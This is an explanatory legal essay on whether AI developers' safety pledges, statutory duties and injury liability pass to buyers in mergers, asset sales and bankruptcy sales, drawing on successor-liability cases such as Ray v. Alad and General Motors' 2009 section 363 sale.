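# Do AI developers' safety obligations survive mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy?

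## How obligations move when a company is sold

An AI developer may owe three kinds of safety obligations: promises it made voluntarily, duties a legislature or regulator imposed on it, and liability to people its models have harmed. When a developer merges with another company, sells or licenses away its models, or goes bankrupt, general rules of company law determine what happens to these obligations. The rules that make the buyer of a business answer for claims against the seller are called successor liability. Judges and legislators developed most of this law for factories, leases and bank loans, and the result depends on both the kind of obligation and the form of the deal.

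### Three kinds of obligation

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no statute required the company to make. The usual AI example is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests its models for and the level of danger at which it would withhold a model. A company that drops its framework breaks that promise, but it is hard to name anyone who could sue.

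Public authorities enforce statutory duties. California, for instance, requires companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation to report critical safety incidents to the state.

Liability concerns harm that has already happened. Suppose a user follows a chatbot's advice about mixing medicines, is hospitalized and sues. Even if the user wins, they can collect only what the defendant is able to pay, so they have reason to care where the company's money and models went in the meantime.

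### Four kinds of transaction

In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company itself, which keeps its assets, contracts and debts. A merger combines two companies into one, which takes on their debts by statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025), "all debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the surviving company, and creditors can enforce them as if it had incurred them.

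Buyers often arrange a merger so that the target survives. In a reverse triangular merger, a subsidiary of the buyer merges into the target, which continues as the buyer's wholly owned subsidiary (Morgan Lewis, *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent*). Roche bought the diagnostics company BioVeris this way in 2007. BioVeris kept its debts and duties, according to Potter Anderson's summary of the later lawsuit, *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. A parent company is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts. The obligations therefore remain with the acquired company, but the new owner decides how much money that company keeps.

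In an asset sale, the buyer chooses which property to buy, such as the brand, the code and the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model work), and by default takes on only the debts it agrees to take. The seller receives the purchase price, keeps its remaining debts, and often dissolves soon afterwards.

AI companies have also made deals in which a larger company licenses a developer's models and hires its founders and researchers. Nobody buys the developer, so it keeps its obligations, though the people who would have carried them out may have left.

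A bankrupt company can sell its property with court approval under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The court's order usually lets the buyer take the property "free and clear" of liens, claims and other interests. Some obligations can still pass to the buyer. In General Motors' bankruptcy sale, for example, the buyer took on recall duties, which were treated separately from injury claims.

The defaults look like this. A contract, a court order or a well-drafted statute can change any of them.

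| Transaction | Voluntary promise: a safety framework | Statutory duty: reporting incidents | Liability: an injured user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or share sale | Remains the company's promise, which the new owner can revise | The company, or the survivor of the merger, still owes it | The user can still sue the company or the survivor |
| Asset sale | Stays with the seller unless the buyer adopts it | Depends on whether the statute names the operator or the trainer | Stays with the seller unless an exception applies |
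| Licence with hiring | Stays with the developer; the licensee follows its own policies | Each company owes whatever its own activities trigger | Stays with the developer |
| Bankruptcy sale | Stays with the bankrupt seller unless the buyer adopts it | Depends on the statute; the buyer owes what its own operations trigger | The user claims against what is left of the seller; the sale order usually shields the buyer |

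### The rule for asset buyers and its exceptions

Buying a company's assets does not by itself make the buyer responsible for the seller's obligations. The law firm Reed Smith traces this rule to an 1890 US Supreme Court case, *Fogg v. Blair*. The standard modern version, which the Supreme Court of California set out in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), has four exceptions.

The simplest way for an obligation to pass to the buyer is assumption, in which the buyer agrees to take on a liability, either expressly in the contract or by implication. Most well-advised buyers list the liabilities they assume and disclaim the rest.

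A second exception covers a de facto merger, which is a sale of assets that has the effect of a merger. The Supreme Court of California noted that California courts had found one where the seller received nothing its creditors could reach. Another court had found one where the buyer paid entirely in its own shares and the seller promptly distributed them to its shareholders and liquidated. A fair cash price is evidence against a de facto merger because creditors can claim the cash. Companies that buy AI start-ups with stock face a greater risk that a court will find one.

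A sale can also be fraudulent, meaning that the parties arranged it to escape the seller's debts. Glenn West, a lawyer who writes on acquisitions, notes in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* that a fraudulent transfer typically lets a creditor recover the property but does not necessarily make the buyer liable as a successor.

States disagree most about the remaining exception, mere continuation, which applies when the buyer is really the seller under another name. In California the plaintiff had to show that the seller received no adequate payment available to its creditors, or that the same people were officers, directors or shareholders of both companies. Delaware is similarly strict. According to West, its courts ask whether the buyer is the same legal entity as the seller, and running the same business is not enough.

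New York has recently been looser. Hunter Boot USA, the American arm of the maker of Wellington boots, sold substantially all its assets to two buyers. Neither took on its Manhattan office lease, and within months it stopped paying rent. The landlord sued the buyers and lost at first. In 2025 an appeals court revived the case on the mere-continuation theory, weighing five factors:

- whether all or substantially all the assets moved to the buyer
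- whether the sale effectively extinguished the seller
- whether the buyer took the same or nearly the same name
- whether it kept officers, directors or employees
- whether it carried on the same business

West objects that nearly any sale of a whole business has all five. That seems right, and it is why the ruling worries buyers. The court decided only that the landlord had pleaded enough for the case to proceed, but the ruling shows that the exceptions apply to ordinary contract debts as well as injury claims.

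The New York Court of Appeals reached a different result in an older case, *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006), on facts that look rather similar. A boy lost parts of several fingers in a sawmill in 1999, and the next year the sawmill's manufacturer sold most of its assets for $300,000. The buyer made sawmills at the same plant with at least some of the same workers, and advertised itself as "formerly S & W Edger Works". The court still held that the buyer fitted none of the four exceptions. One difference is that the seller continued to exist under a new name and paid its outstanding corporate debts after the closing, whereas Hunter Boot USA told its landlord that it would dissolve and had no money for rent.

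Suppose a buyer acquires a chatbot's weights, code and name, keeps the engineers and runs the same service while the seller dissolves. A user whom the chatbot injured before the sale would have an argument that the buyer is liable in New York, and perhaps in New Jersey, on West's reading of a 2025 federal decision. In Delaware the argument probably fails unless the two companies shared owners or managers. In Texas it almost certainly fails, because the legislature has abolished both the mere-continuation and de facto merger exceptions. The parties could dispute which state's law governs.

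Courts and legislatures have added to the four exceptions where they thought the general rule left people unpaid who should have been paid. A minority of states recognise a product-line exception, under which a buyer who continues a seller's product line may be liable for defects in units the seller sold. Reed Smith lists statutory and regulatory exceptions for unpaid taxes, environmental liabilities and unfunded pensions. The Supreme Court of California observed that, in labour cases, the US Supreme Court gives the general rule substantial weight but will not follow it where that would unduly thwart federal labour policy. Each of these exceptions exists because a court or legislature decided that a particular obligation matters more than the free transfer of assets.

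### Past acts, present operators and trainers

Whether a buyer is bound by an obligation depends largely on what triggers it. If the seller released a model that harmed someone, the injury claim arises from the seller's past act, so it stays with the seller unless an exception applies. A duty to report incidents may instead apply to whoever now operates the system. The buyer would then owe that duty in its own right from its first day of operation, regardless of successor liability.

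A third possibility is that a statute puts the reporting duty on the company that trained the model. If that company sells the weights and no longer runs the service, it may never hear of an incident that the buyer would hear of. Read literally, the statute would still place the duty on the seller, which is less able to perform it, or on nobody if the seller has dissolved. California, New York and the European Union each have their own definition of who counts as the developer, so the same sale can have different results under each.

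A duty that falls on the operator can leave out people who were hurt before the current operator took over. In the sawmill case, the boy's mother also alleged a failure to warn. An intermediate court, deciding whether New York had jurisdiction over the buyer, reasoned that any duty the buyer had to warn arose only once it had acquired the assets, which was after the accident. Similarly, a new operator may well have to warn users about a fault it discovers in an old AI model and still owe nothing to users whom the fault hurt before the sale.

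### What voluntary pledges are worth in law

Two sets of pledges matter most. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Inflection, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). These included having testers try to elicit harmful behavior from models before major releases, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. That September eight more companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, and Apple joined in July 2024.

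The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, and others joined later. AGORA keeps an archived copy under the same title (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

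Neither set of promises mentions successors, mergers or sales of models. The closest provision in the White House text is a promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, and to store the weights in a way that reduces the risk of "unsanctioned release". A sale that the board approves is presumably not unsanctioned, even if the buyer's security is worse. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, and only those of models more powerful than the frontier when the company signed (in the September version, than the company's own best model), so it may never have covered an older, released model that a buyer acquires.

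The provisions on duration also do little to bind a new owner. The companies said they intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A sale therefore does not end the commitments, but nothing transfers them to the buyer. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. A new owner could therefore rewrite a signatory's safety framework and still comply with the pledge by publishing its reasons.

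Compliance was patchy even without a change of owner. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, while Inflection scored 36.7% and Apple 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, arguably the commitment that matters most when weights are for sale. A zero means the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgments, in large part because the wording was vague. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody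 set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, so no official body is responsible for noticing when one lapses after a sale.

The main indirect route to enforcement is deception law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's summary of the standard in *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). On this theory, a company misleads customers if it tells them that outsiders test its models before release and they don't, even if nobody forced it to promise that testing.

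The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, argued that the FTC can enforce the White House pledges on this basis, while conceding that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) was more guarded, saying the pledges offered "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that Section 5 covers AI products, but it targets conduct quite different from breaking a safety pledge. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), it is aimed at companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives, such as ideological agendas.

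There is a precedent for applying Section 5 across an acquisition. When Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, Jessica Rich, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had made clear privacy promises to its users and had to keep them "regardless of the acquisition". If it didn't, she warned, both companies could be in violation. FTC staff repeated the point in March 2015. *FTC Cautions on Use of Consumer Data Following Business Acquisitions*, by Smith, Gambrell & Russell, reports that the first option staff suggested to acquirers was to keep honouring the target's promises.

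It is doubtful how far this applies to AI safety. The letter was a staff warning that no court tested. WhatsApp continued to exist after the deal, and both companies had told users that its practices would not change, whereas an asset buyer that never repeats the seller's pledge has made no such statement. Privacy promises also cover data that users handed over while the promise stood. The FTC treats using that data inconsistently with the promise, without consent, as potentially unfair in itself, even if the company has announced a new policy. A safety framework mostly concerns models that the company has not yet released. If a buyer announces before the deal closes that it will not follow the seller's framework for future models, it has probably deceived no one.

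## Ray v. Alad: when a buyer inherits claims over an old product line

On 24 March 1969 Herbert Ray, who worked for a contractor, fell from a ladder at the University of California, Los Angeles. He said the ladder was defective and sued Alad Corporation, which made ladders of that brand. But an older company of the same name had made this ladder. The older company had sold its business in July 1968 and filed its dissolution papers that August. Ray's lawsuit led to the product-line exception.

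### Why the ordinary rule protected the buyer

Lighting Maintenance Corporation bought the ladder factory, the stock, the customer lists and the Alad name. It paid a little over $207,000 in all, including fees to the old owners for consulting and for agreeing not to compete. The sale contract required the old company to dissolve as soon as practical and to help set up a new "Alad Corporation". The factory closed for about a week for a stocktake. Then the same workers went back to making the same ladders from the same designs, and the same salespeople sold them. Apart from a redesigned logo, customers had no sign that anything had changed.

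None of the four traditional exceptions covered this sale. The buyer had agreed only to pay for materials on order and to fill outstanding orders, so it had not assumed injury claims. Nobody alleged fraud. The sale was not a de facto merger, because the old company received cash and a promissory note that its creditors could have reached. The new company was not a mere continuation of the old one, because nobody disputed that the price was adequate and the two had no officers, directors or shareholders in common. The old general manager stayed for about six months, but only as a paid consultant.

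The trial court therefore gave judgment for the buyer without a trial, but the Supreme Court of California reversed. It kept the general rule for the seller's other debts and made an exception for strict products liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. The court gave three reasons. The acquisition had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy against the old company. The new company could spread the cost of injuries among its customers, as the old one had. And it was fair to make the new company pay because it was profiting from the old one's goodwill, the reputation and customer loyalty that came with its name.

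### What a claimant has to prove

California courts require proof of all three grounds. Claimants have had the most trouble proving that their remedy against the old company was destroyed. Ray could show this because he fell more than six months after the old company certified that it had paid its known debts and distributed what was left to its shareholders. California law did not require the company to set aside money for future accidents. Its insurance probably wouldn't have helped either, since product policies usually cover only accidents that occur while the policy is in force.

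The acquisition must have contributed to the seller's disappearance, though the buyer need not have forced the seller to close. The California Court of Appeal's *Hernandez v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car Company of San Francisco* (2019) shows how strictly courts apply this requirement. An 11-year-old girl suffered severe injuries in a 1992 Oldsmobile that the National rental company had once owned. National had sold its rental business in 1995 for about $1.5 billion and merged into its parent, General Motors, the next year. The court held that the business's later owners had not inherited her claim, because after the sale she could still have pursued General Motors. By the time of the ruling, General Motors had gone bankrupt and her suit against it had stalled, so a claimant can fail this test and still have nobody to collect from.

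To prove that the buyer can spread the risk, a claimant needs evidence about what the buyer knows of the risk and whether it can include the cost in its prices. The new Alad had the old designs, the old factory workers and the old manager's advice. It could therefore estimate the danger from ladders already in use about as well as the old company could, insure against it, and add the cost to the price of new ladders. The court said that strict liability does not depend on which party is richer.

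Goodwill is usually easier to prove. The new Alad used the old trade name, solicited the old customers and presented itself as the same enterprise. A company that bought the machinery at auction and sold ladders under its own name would have gained little of the old company's goodwill.

Few claimants have met all three conditions. Stanley (1998), a lawyer at Reed Smith, described a ruling that year, more than twenty years after *Ray*, as only the second in which a California court had held a buyer liable under the exception.

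### Which states adopted the exception

Judge Bowes (2026), dissenting in the Pennsylvania case *Burnley v. Loews Hotel*, listed appellate decisions, including some from states with a related rule called continuity of enterprise. Under that rule, a buyer that carries on the seller's business can be liable even if the two companies had no owners in common.

| Approach | States |
|---|---|
| Product-line exception | California, Mississippi, New Jersey, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Washington |
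| Continuity of enterprise | Alabama, Alaska, Michigan |
| Traditional exceptions only | Northeast: New York, Massachusetts, Vermont, New Hampshire. South: Texas, Florida, Virginia, Maryland, Kentucky. Midwest: Illinois, Ohio, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Indiana, Missouri, Iowa, Nebraska, South Dakota, North Dakota. West: Utah, Colorado, Arizona |

The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise US law for judges, sided with the states that refused. Section 12 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, completed in 1997, makes a buyer liable for the seller's defective products only under the four traditional exceptions. Its notes described "overwhelming judicial rejection" of the wider exceptions.

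That was an exaggeration, according to Cupp and Frost in *Successor Liability for Defective Products*. Cupp had earlier counted eighteen states that followed the traditional rule in 1999 and thirteen that followed a wider one, and more Americans lived in the thirteen. By mid-2006 the count was nineteen to twelve. New York had been among the thirteen because of lower-court rulings, until its highest court refused the exception in June 2006. Some states are also hard to classify. Cupp and Frost put Ohio with the continuity-of-enterprise states, while Bowes lists it among those that refused.

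Pennsylvania's version is looser than California's. Its courts weigh the three grounds along with other facts but don't require any of the three. In September 2014 Dana Burnley broke her ankle at a Philadelphia hotel when she tripped on a defective cable protector, a cover for wires on the floor. The following April the company behind that brand sold the business to Checkers Industrial Products for $160,000 plus a percentage of five years' sales. The contract left existing injury claims with the seller, which stayed in business for years. Checkers never made protectors with the defect, and there was no evidence that it knew of the bad batch when it bought the business. A jury still found Checkers liable, and in March 2026 the state's Superior Court affirmed a judgment of about $7.35 million in *Burnley v. Loews Hotel* (2026), with Judge Lane writing the lead opinion.

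The product-line exception may not last in Pennsylvania. Judge Beck (2026) noted that it had been binding precedent there for nearly half a century, but the state's Supreme Court has never endorsed it. Judge Bowes of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania would abolish it. Another judge of that court would too, but voted to affirm because Checkers had not properly raised the question.

### Whether inherited claims break up sound businesses

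New York's reasons for refusing to adopt the rule are typical. In *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006), Judge Read answered each of the California grounds, borrowing heavily from courts in Wisconsin and Florida. Read wrote that the claimant's problem is having nobody left to sue, but that this does not explain why the buyer should solve it. Read also reasoned that small manufacturers struggle to insure products that somebody else made, and cannot simply raise prices when they compete with large ones. And a buyer has already paid for the seller's goodwill in the purchase price, so liability would make it pay twice.

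Buyers who know in advance that old claims come with the business will offer less for it, which weakens the point about paying twice. The California court had likewise observed that, without successor liability, the seller can gain a windfall by charging more for the business and then dissolving.

Read's more serious worry was that the exception would deter people from buying manufacturers, and that owners would liquidate them instead. The law professor Richard Epstein developed this objection in a 2002 article that Cupp and Frost discuss. Owners who face large claims could sell the assets to different buyers, pay out the proceeds and wind up the company. The business would lose the value it had as a working whole, and injured people might still recover nothing.

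Making buyers inherit claims gives owners a reason to break up a business only when the expected claims exceed the value of keeping it together. Suppose a business is worth $100 million whole and $80 million in pieces. If a buyer of the whole business expects to inherit $10 million in claims, it will offer about $90 million, and the owners will still sell the business whole. If the buyer expects $30 million in claims, it will offer only about $70 million, and the owners will do better by selling the pieces. The Alaska Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2001 when it adopted continuity of enterprise in a case about a defective rifle. It thought the rule would not discourage large sales as long as the expected claims were smaller than the value of the seller's goodwill.

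AI companies may be easier to break up than ladder factories. One buyer can take the weights and another the user accounts, while the engineers find jobs at a third company. If a break-up loses little value, avoiding even modest claims could make it worthwhile.

Cupp and Frost reply that buyers can insure against old claims and deduct the cost from the price, so that the seller pays for its own defects. Epstein and another law professor, Marie Reilly, doubted that anyone could price or insure a danger nobody knew about, and gave asbestos as an example. Cupp and Frost answer that such dangers are rare, and that most courts impose liability for faulty designs and missing warnings only if the manufacturer knew or could have known of the risk. They also see no evidence that the exception has caused businesses significant problems in the states that use it. This is weak evidence that the exception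 does little harm, because court records would show little about a company whose owners broke it up to avoid the rule.

This reply does not fit *Burnley* well. The defect was a manufacturing flaw, for which a company can be liable even if it could not have known of the danger. The seller did know, but there was no evidence that it told the buyer, and a buyer could hardly have deducted the cost of a claim it had never heard of. The judgment was about 46 times what Checkers paid up front. A buyer can hold back part of the price or ask the seller to promise reimbursement, but that promise is worth little if the seller is about to dissolve.

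### The duty to warn the seller's customers

A buyer that inherits no claims may still have to warn people about products the seller sold. Timothy and Debra Tabor bought a food dehydrator in 1996, not knowing that its manufacturer had recalled it as a fire hazard. The manufacturer sold the product line the next year, and the new owners kept making dehydrators under the old brand. In 1998 a fire destroyed the Tabors' home, and they blamed the dehydrator. In *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007), Chief Justice Durham refused to adopt the product-line exception in Utah but accepted section 13 of the same Restatement, which makes a buyer liable for harm caused by its own failure to warn.

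The duty arises only if the buyer has a continuing relationship with the seller's customers. Agreeing to maintain or repair the old products is enough, and so is a similar relationship from which the buyer could profit. It must also be true that a reasonable company would give a warning, which requires that:

- the buyer knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of the danger
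- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

Durham added that warning retailers is not enough if the buyer has a reasonable way to reach the product's users. The claimant must also show that the missing warning caused the harm. The federal trial judge in the Tabors' case thought they had not shown this.

### A worked example: the retrained chatbot

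Suppose a start-up's chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about mixing medicines in January, and the user ends up in hospital. In March the start-up sells the chatbot's weights, brand and user accounts for cash. The contract requires the start-up to dissolve, and it does so in May. Meanwhile the buyer retrains the model. In June the user sues the buyer in California. The buyer never agreed to take on such claims, and the two companies had no owners or managers in common.

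**The destroyed remedy.** The clause requiring the start-up to dissolve helps the user, as a similar clause helped Ray, but the date of the injury does not. Ray fell after the old company had dissolved. The Supreme Court of California contrasted his case with that of a child hurt almost three years before a sale, whose family could have sued the manufacturer while it was still in business. If the chatbot's user complained in February, the start-up knew of the claim and should have provided for it before paying its shareholders. A court might then say that the user had a remedy and should have used it. If the start-up dissolved before anyone connected the injury with the chatbot, the case looks much more like Ray's.

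The buyer can spread the cost of claims among its customers by raising its subscription price. It is less clear whether the buyer could have estimated that cost. An engineer can learn a good deal from ladder designs about how old ladders will fail, but a file of weights contains no record of what a chatbot told people last January. The user would therefore want to prove that the buyer also received chat logs, complaints or safety test results, or hired engineers who knew about the problem.

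**Goodwill.** The buyer paid for the brand and the users and kept both. This is the user's strongest ground.

**Whether a chatbot is a product.** The *Ray* exception grew out of strict products liability, so the user has to show that the chatbot is a product and that the advice came from a defect in it. A federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot's design proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), and new European Union rules expressly count software as a product, but neither binds a California court. The buyer would argue that advice is a service. It could cite the California Court of Appeal's *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc.* (1999), in which a property owner sued the buyer of a firm that had worked on a hillside site before the slope gave way. The trial judge ruled that *Ray* applies only to strict products liability.

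Users pay for access and never own a copy of the model, but that probably matters less. In 1970 the state's highest court held that a company leasing trucks on a large scale could be strictly liable, just as a seller could. The dissenting judge in *Hernandez* recounted that ruling at length.

Courts disagree about whether a buyer that fixes a defect is still liable for the seller's older products. According to K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Washington ruled in a 2025 asbestos case that a buyer is liable as successor only if its own version of the product also contained asbestos. In 2024, a Pennsylvania court upheld liability against a seller of talcum powder without any evidence that its own powder ever contained asbestos. A buyer that retrained the chatbot to stop giving the dangerous advice would therefore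 have a good defense under the Washington ruling, but probably not in Pennsylvania. California may be closer to Pennsylvania, since Cupp and Frost cite a 1979 California ruling that held a buyer liable even though it had not continued an identical product line.

The Washington approach is attractive for AI models because it gives buyers a reason to repair what they buy, but it would be hard to apply. Whether a product contains asbestos is a yes-or-no question, but retraining a chatbot might only reduce how often it gives dangerous advice, say from once in a hundred conversations to once in ten thousand. It isn't obvious whether a court would call that the same defect.

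If the start-up had instead filed for bankruptcy before the sale, the user would almost certainly lose in California, because the bankruptcy, not the buyer, destroyed the remedy. The California Court of Appeal relied on a 1991 case about a man who was badly burned while installing an antenna. The manufacturer had gone bankrupt, and the buyer had acquired nearly all its assets from the bankruptcy trustee and sold the same antenna under the same name. The judges accepted that the bankruptcy was the only difference from *Ray*, but the man still lost. To win, he would have needed evidence that the buyer helped cause the bankruptcy or that the bankruptcy was a trick to avoid *Ray*. If the start-up was insolvent but had not filed, the buyer could similarly argue that the sale took nothing from the user, whose claim was already nearly worthless.

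The New Jersey Superior Court was more receptive to claimants in 1989. It considered the argument that successor liability lowers the price of a bankrupt company's assets and so favors injured people over other creditors. The state's Supreme Court had already answered that the assets were subject to the same potential claims before the sale, so a price that reflects those claims is more accurate. A user in New Jersey might have a claim even after a bankruptcy sale, unless the sale order barred it, as General Motors' order was meant to do.

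The buyer may also have its own duty to warn users, whether or not it inherits the seller's liability. It holds the users' accounts, earns money from them and can message them at almost no cost. If it discovers during retraining that the old model gave dangerous advice about medicines, and a court treats the chatbot as a product, the conditions in section 13 look easy to meet in a state that has adopted it. Someone still following a medication schedule that the chatbot wrote in January could then sue the buyer if they fell ill in June because it sent no warning. They could do so even in a state like Utah, where the user hospitalized in January could not sue the buyer.

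## General Motors: a bankruptcy sale that separated recall duties from injury claims

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars because a weak ignition switch could shut off the engine on the road and disable the airbags. Old GM, the company that had designed the switch and built most of the cars, went bankrupt in June 2009 and sold its business to a new company, New GM. New GM had promised to handle recalls of the old cars, but the court order approving the sale shielded it from claims over crashes before the sale closed.

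### How a section 363 sale works

A bankrupt company that wants to keep its business going usually proposes a reorganization plan. It tells creditors how much each group would get, and they vote, which can take years. A sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code can close in weeks, and creditors can object but do not vote. It usually goes like this:

1. The company files for bankruptcy, normally stays in charge of its own affairs, and asks the court for permission to sell.
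2. Often it already has a stalking horse, a bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum terms for an auction. Rivals have until a deadline to bid more.
3. The company notifies its creditors, who can object.
4. The judge holds a hearing and approves the sale if there is a good business reason for it.
5. The buyer takes over the business, and the seller's creditors share the price in an order of priority set by statute.

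Injured people are usually unsecured creditors, meaning they have no right to any particular property if the company doesn't pay. They are among the last creditors to be paid and often collect little, so they would much rather sue the buyer.

The obstacle to injury claims against the buyer is Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if at least one of five conditions holds. For example, the holder of the interest may consent, or a court could compel the holder to accept money instead. A mortgage is plainly an interest in property, but it is much less clear that someone injured by a ladder has an interest in the factory that made it.

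### How courts came to treat claims as interests in property

The leading case involved flight attendants at Trans World Airlines (TWA), which used to put them on leave as soon as they became pregnant. In 1995 TWA settled a discrimination suit by giving about 2,000 attendants an average of 25 free-travel vouchers each, which many saved for retirement. TWA went bankrupt in 2001, and American Airlines, the only bidder to meet the court's conditions, bought nearly all its assets for $742 million. The sale order cancelled any duty American might have had to honor the vouchers or to answer 29 pending discrimination charges.

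The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the order. Judge Fuentes (2003) reasoned in *In re: Trans World Airlines, Inc.* that an interest in property includes any obligation that arises from the property sold. If TWA had not invested in an airline, it would not have employed the attendants, and they would have had no claims. The claims also met one of the five conditions, because a court could put a dollar value on them.

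Fuentes also gave two practical reasons. Letting these claimants sue American would have moved them ahead of creditors whom the Bankruptcy Code ranks higher. American might also have bid less if it had to take on the claims, when the likely alternative to a sale was a piecemeal liquidation and the loss of some 20,000 jobs.

In 2009 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied this reasoning to injury claims. It held that the buyer of Chrysler's business could take it free of existing claims over defective cars. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling because the case had become moot, but the Second Circuit took the same view in the General Motors case.

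### The argument that the statute does not say this

Some bankruptcy judges had read section 363(f) more narrowly. One wrote in 1987 that people with injury claims "have no specific interest in a debtor's property", so the section did not apply to them. The Code's wording gives this reading some support, because the provision on reorganization plans frees property from "all claims and interests", whereas section 363(f) mentions only an interest. As Judge Oetken recounted in *In Re: Grumman Olson Industries, Inc.* (2012), objectors to the Chrysler sale argued that Congress had left out claims deliberately, because creditors have fewer procedural rights in a sale. The Second Circuit answered that harmonizing the two provisions made sense now that companies sold whole businesses under section 363.

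Fuentes objected to the narrow reading because one of the five conditions applies only if the interest is a lien, which implies that some interests are not liens. That is true, but leases and rights of way across land are such interests, so the condition does not show that an injury claim is an interest in property too.

Another difficulty comes from the neighboring subsection of *11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*, which lets anyone with an interest in the property ask for "adequate protection" of that interest and then requires the court to block the sale or attach conditions. If injury claims are interests, injured people should presumably get this protection too. But that would give their claims higher priority for payment, which the broad reading is supposed to prevent.

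Judge Richard Posner also criticized the argument about price, in a 1994 case that Oetken quotes at length. He agreed that buyers pay more if a court shields them from lawsuits, but he thought the same reasoning would justify shielding them from any law that lowered the value of what they bought. A bankrupt company's property would then be worth more than the same property owned by anyone else, and healthy companies would have a reason to go bankrupt.

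The narrow reading seems to me closer to the text, but courts have mostly adopted the broad one. For an AI developer's customers, the practical questions are which claims a sale order covers and whom it binds.

### What New GM took on and what it left behind

Old GM had lost more than $70 billion in a year and a half by the time it filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. The same day, it asked the court to approve a sale to New GM, a company that the US Treasury would mostly own. The judge heard over 850 objections in three days. The Center for Auto Safety and other consumer groups objected that Old GM had given no business justification for shielding the buyer from successor claims. The judge approved the sale on 5 July, and it closed on 10 July.

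New GM agreed to take on fifteen categories of liability in the *GM Master Sale and Purchase Agreement*. In a separate section, it agreed to meet federal recall requirements for cars Old GM had made. The Second Circuit's 2016 decision describes how the other liabilities were divided. It is reproduced in full in Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing by the trust that paid Old GM's creditors.

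| Obligation concerning Old GM's cars | Who had it after the sale |
|---|---|
| Recalls under federal law | New GM |
| Repairs under written warranties | New GM |
| Claims under state "lemon laws", which give buyers a remedy for cars that repairs don't fix | New GM |
| Injuries in accidents after the closing | New GM |
| Injuries in accidents before the closing | Old GM |
| Owners' economic losses, such as a car's lower resale value | Old GM |

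New GM agreed to accept the lemon-law claims only during the hearing, after state attorneys general argued that President Obama had promised to stand behind GM's warranties. They cited no law that required New GM to accept the claims.

Old GM kept $1.175 billion in cash and some property, and received a tenth of New GM's shares. It gave creditors until 30 November 2009 to file claims. Under the contract, New GM would issue another 10 million shares to help pay unsecured claims if the court estimated that the valid ones exceeded $35 billion. Those claims came to about $32 billion. By March 2014, weeks after the first ignition-switch recall, the creditors' trust had handed out roughly 90% of its New GM securities.

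### What staff knew about the switch

The ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy keychain or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which cut the engine, the power steering and the power brakes, and stopped the airbags from deploying in a crash. Prototypes failed Old GM's tests throughout development, and one engineer called the part "the switch from hell", but the company approved it in May 2002.

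Customers complained of stalling almost immediately. Old GM classified the stalling as a customer satisfaction issue, although some of its engineers had understood since 2001 that turning off the ignition could disable the airbags. It rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In 2006 engineers changed the switch without giving it a new part number, which would have signaled the change. In February 2007 the legal department received a state trooper's report linking the switch to a crash in which the airbags had failed. By May 2009, a month before the bankruptcy, staff thought the switch was one of the two most likely explanations for such failures.

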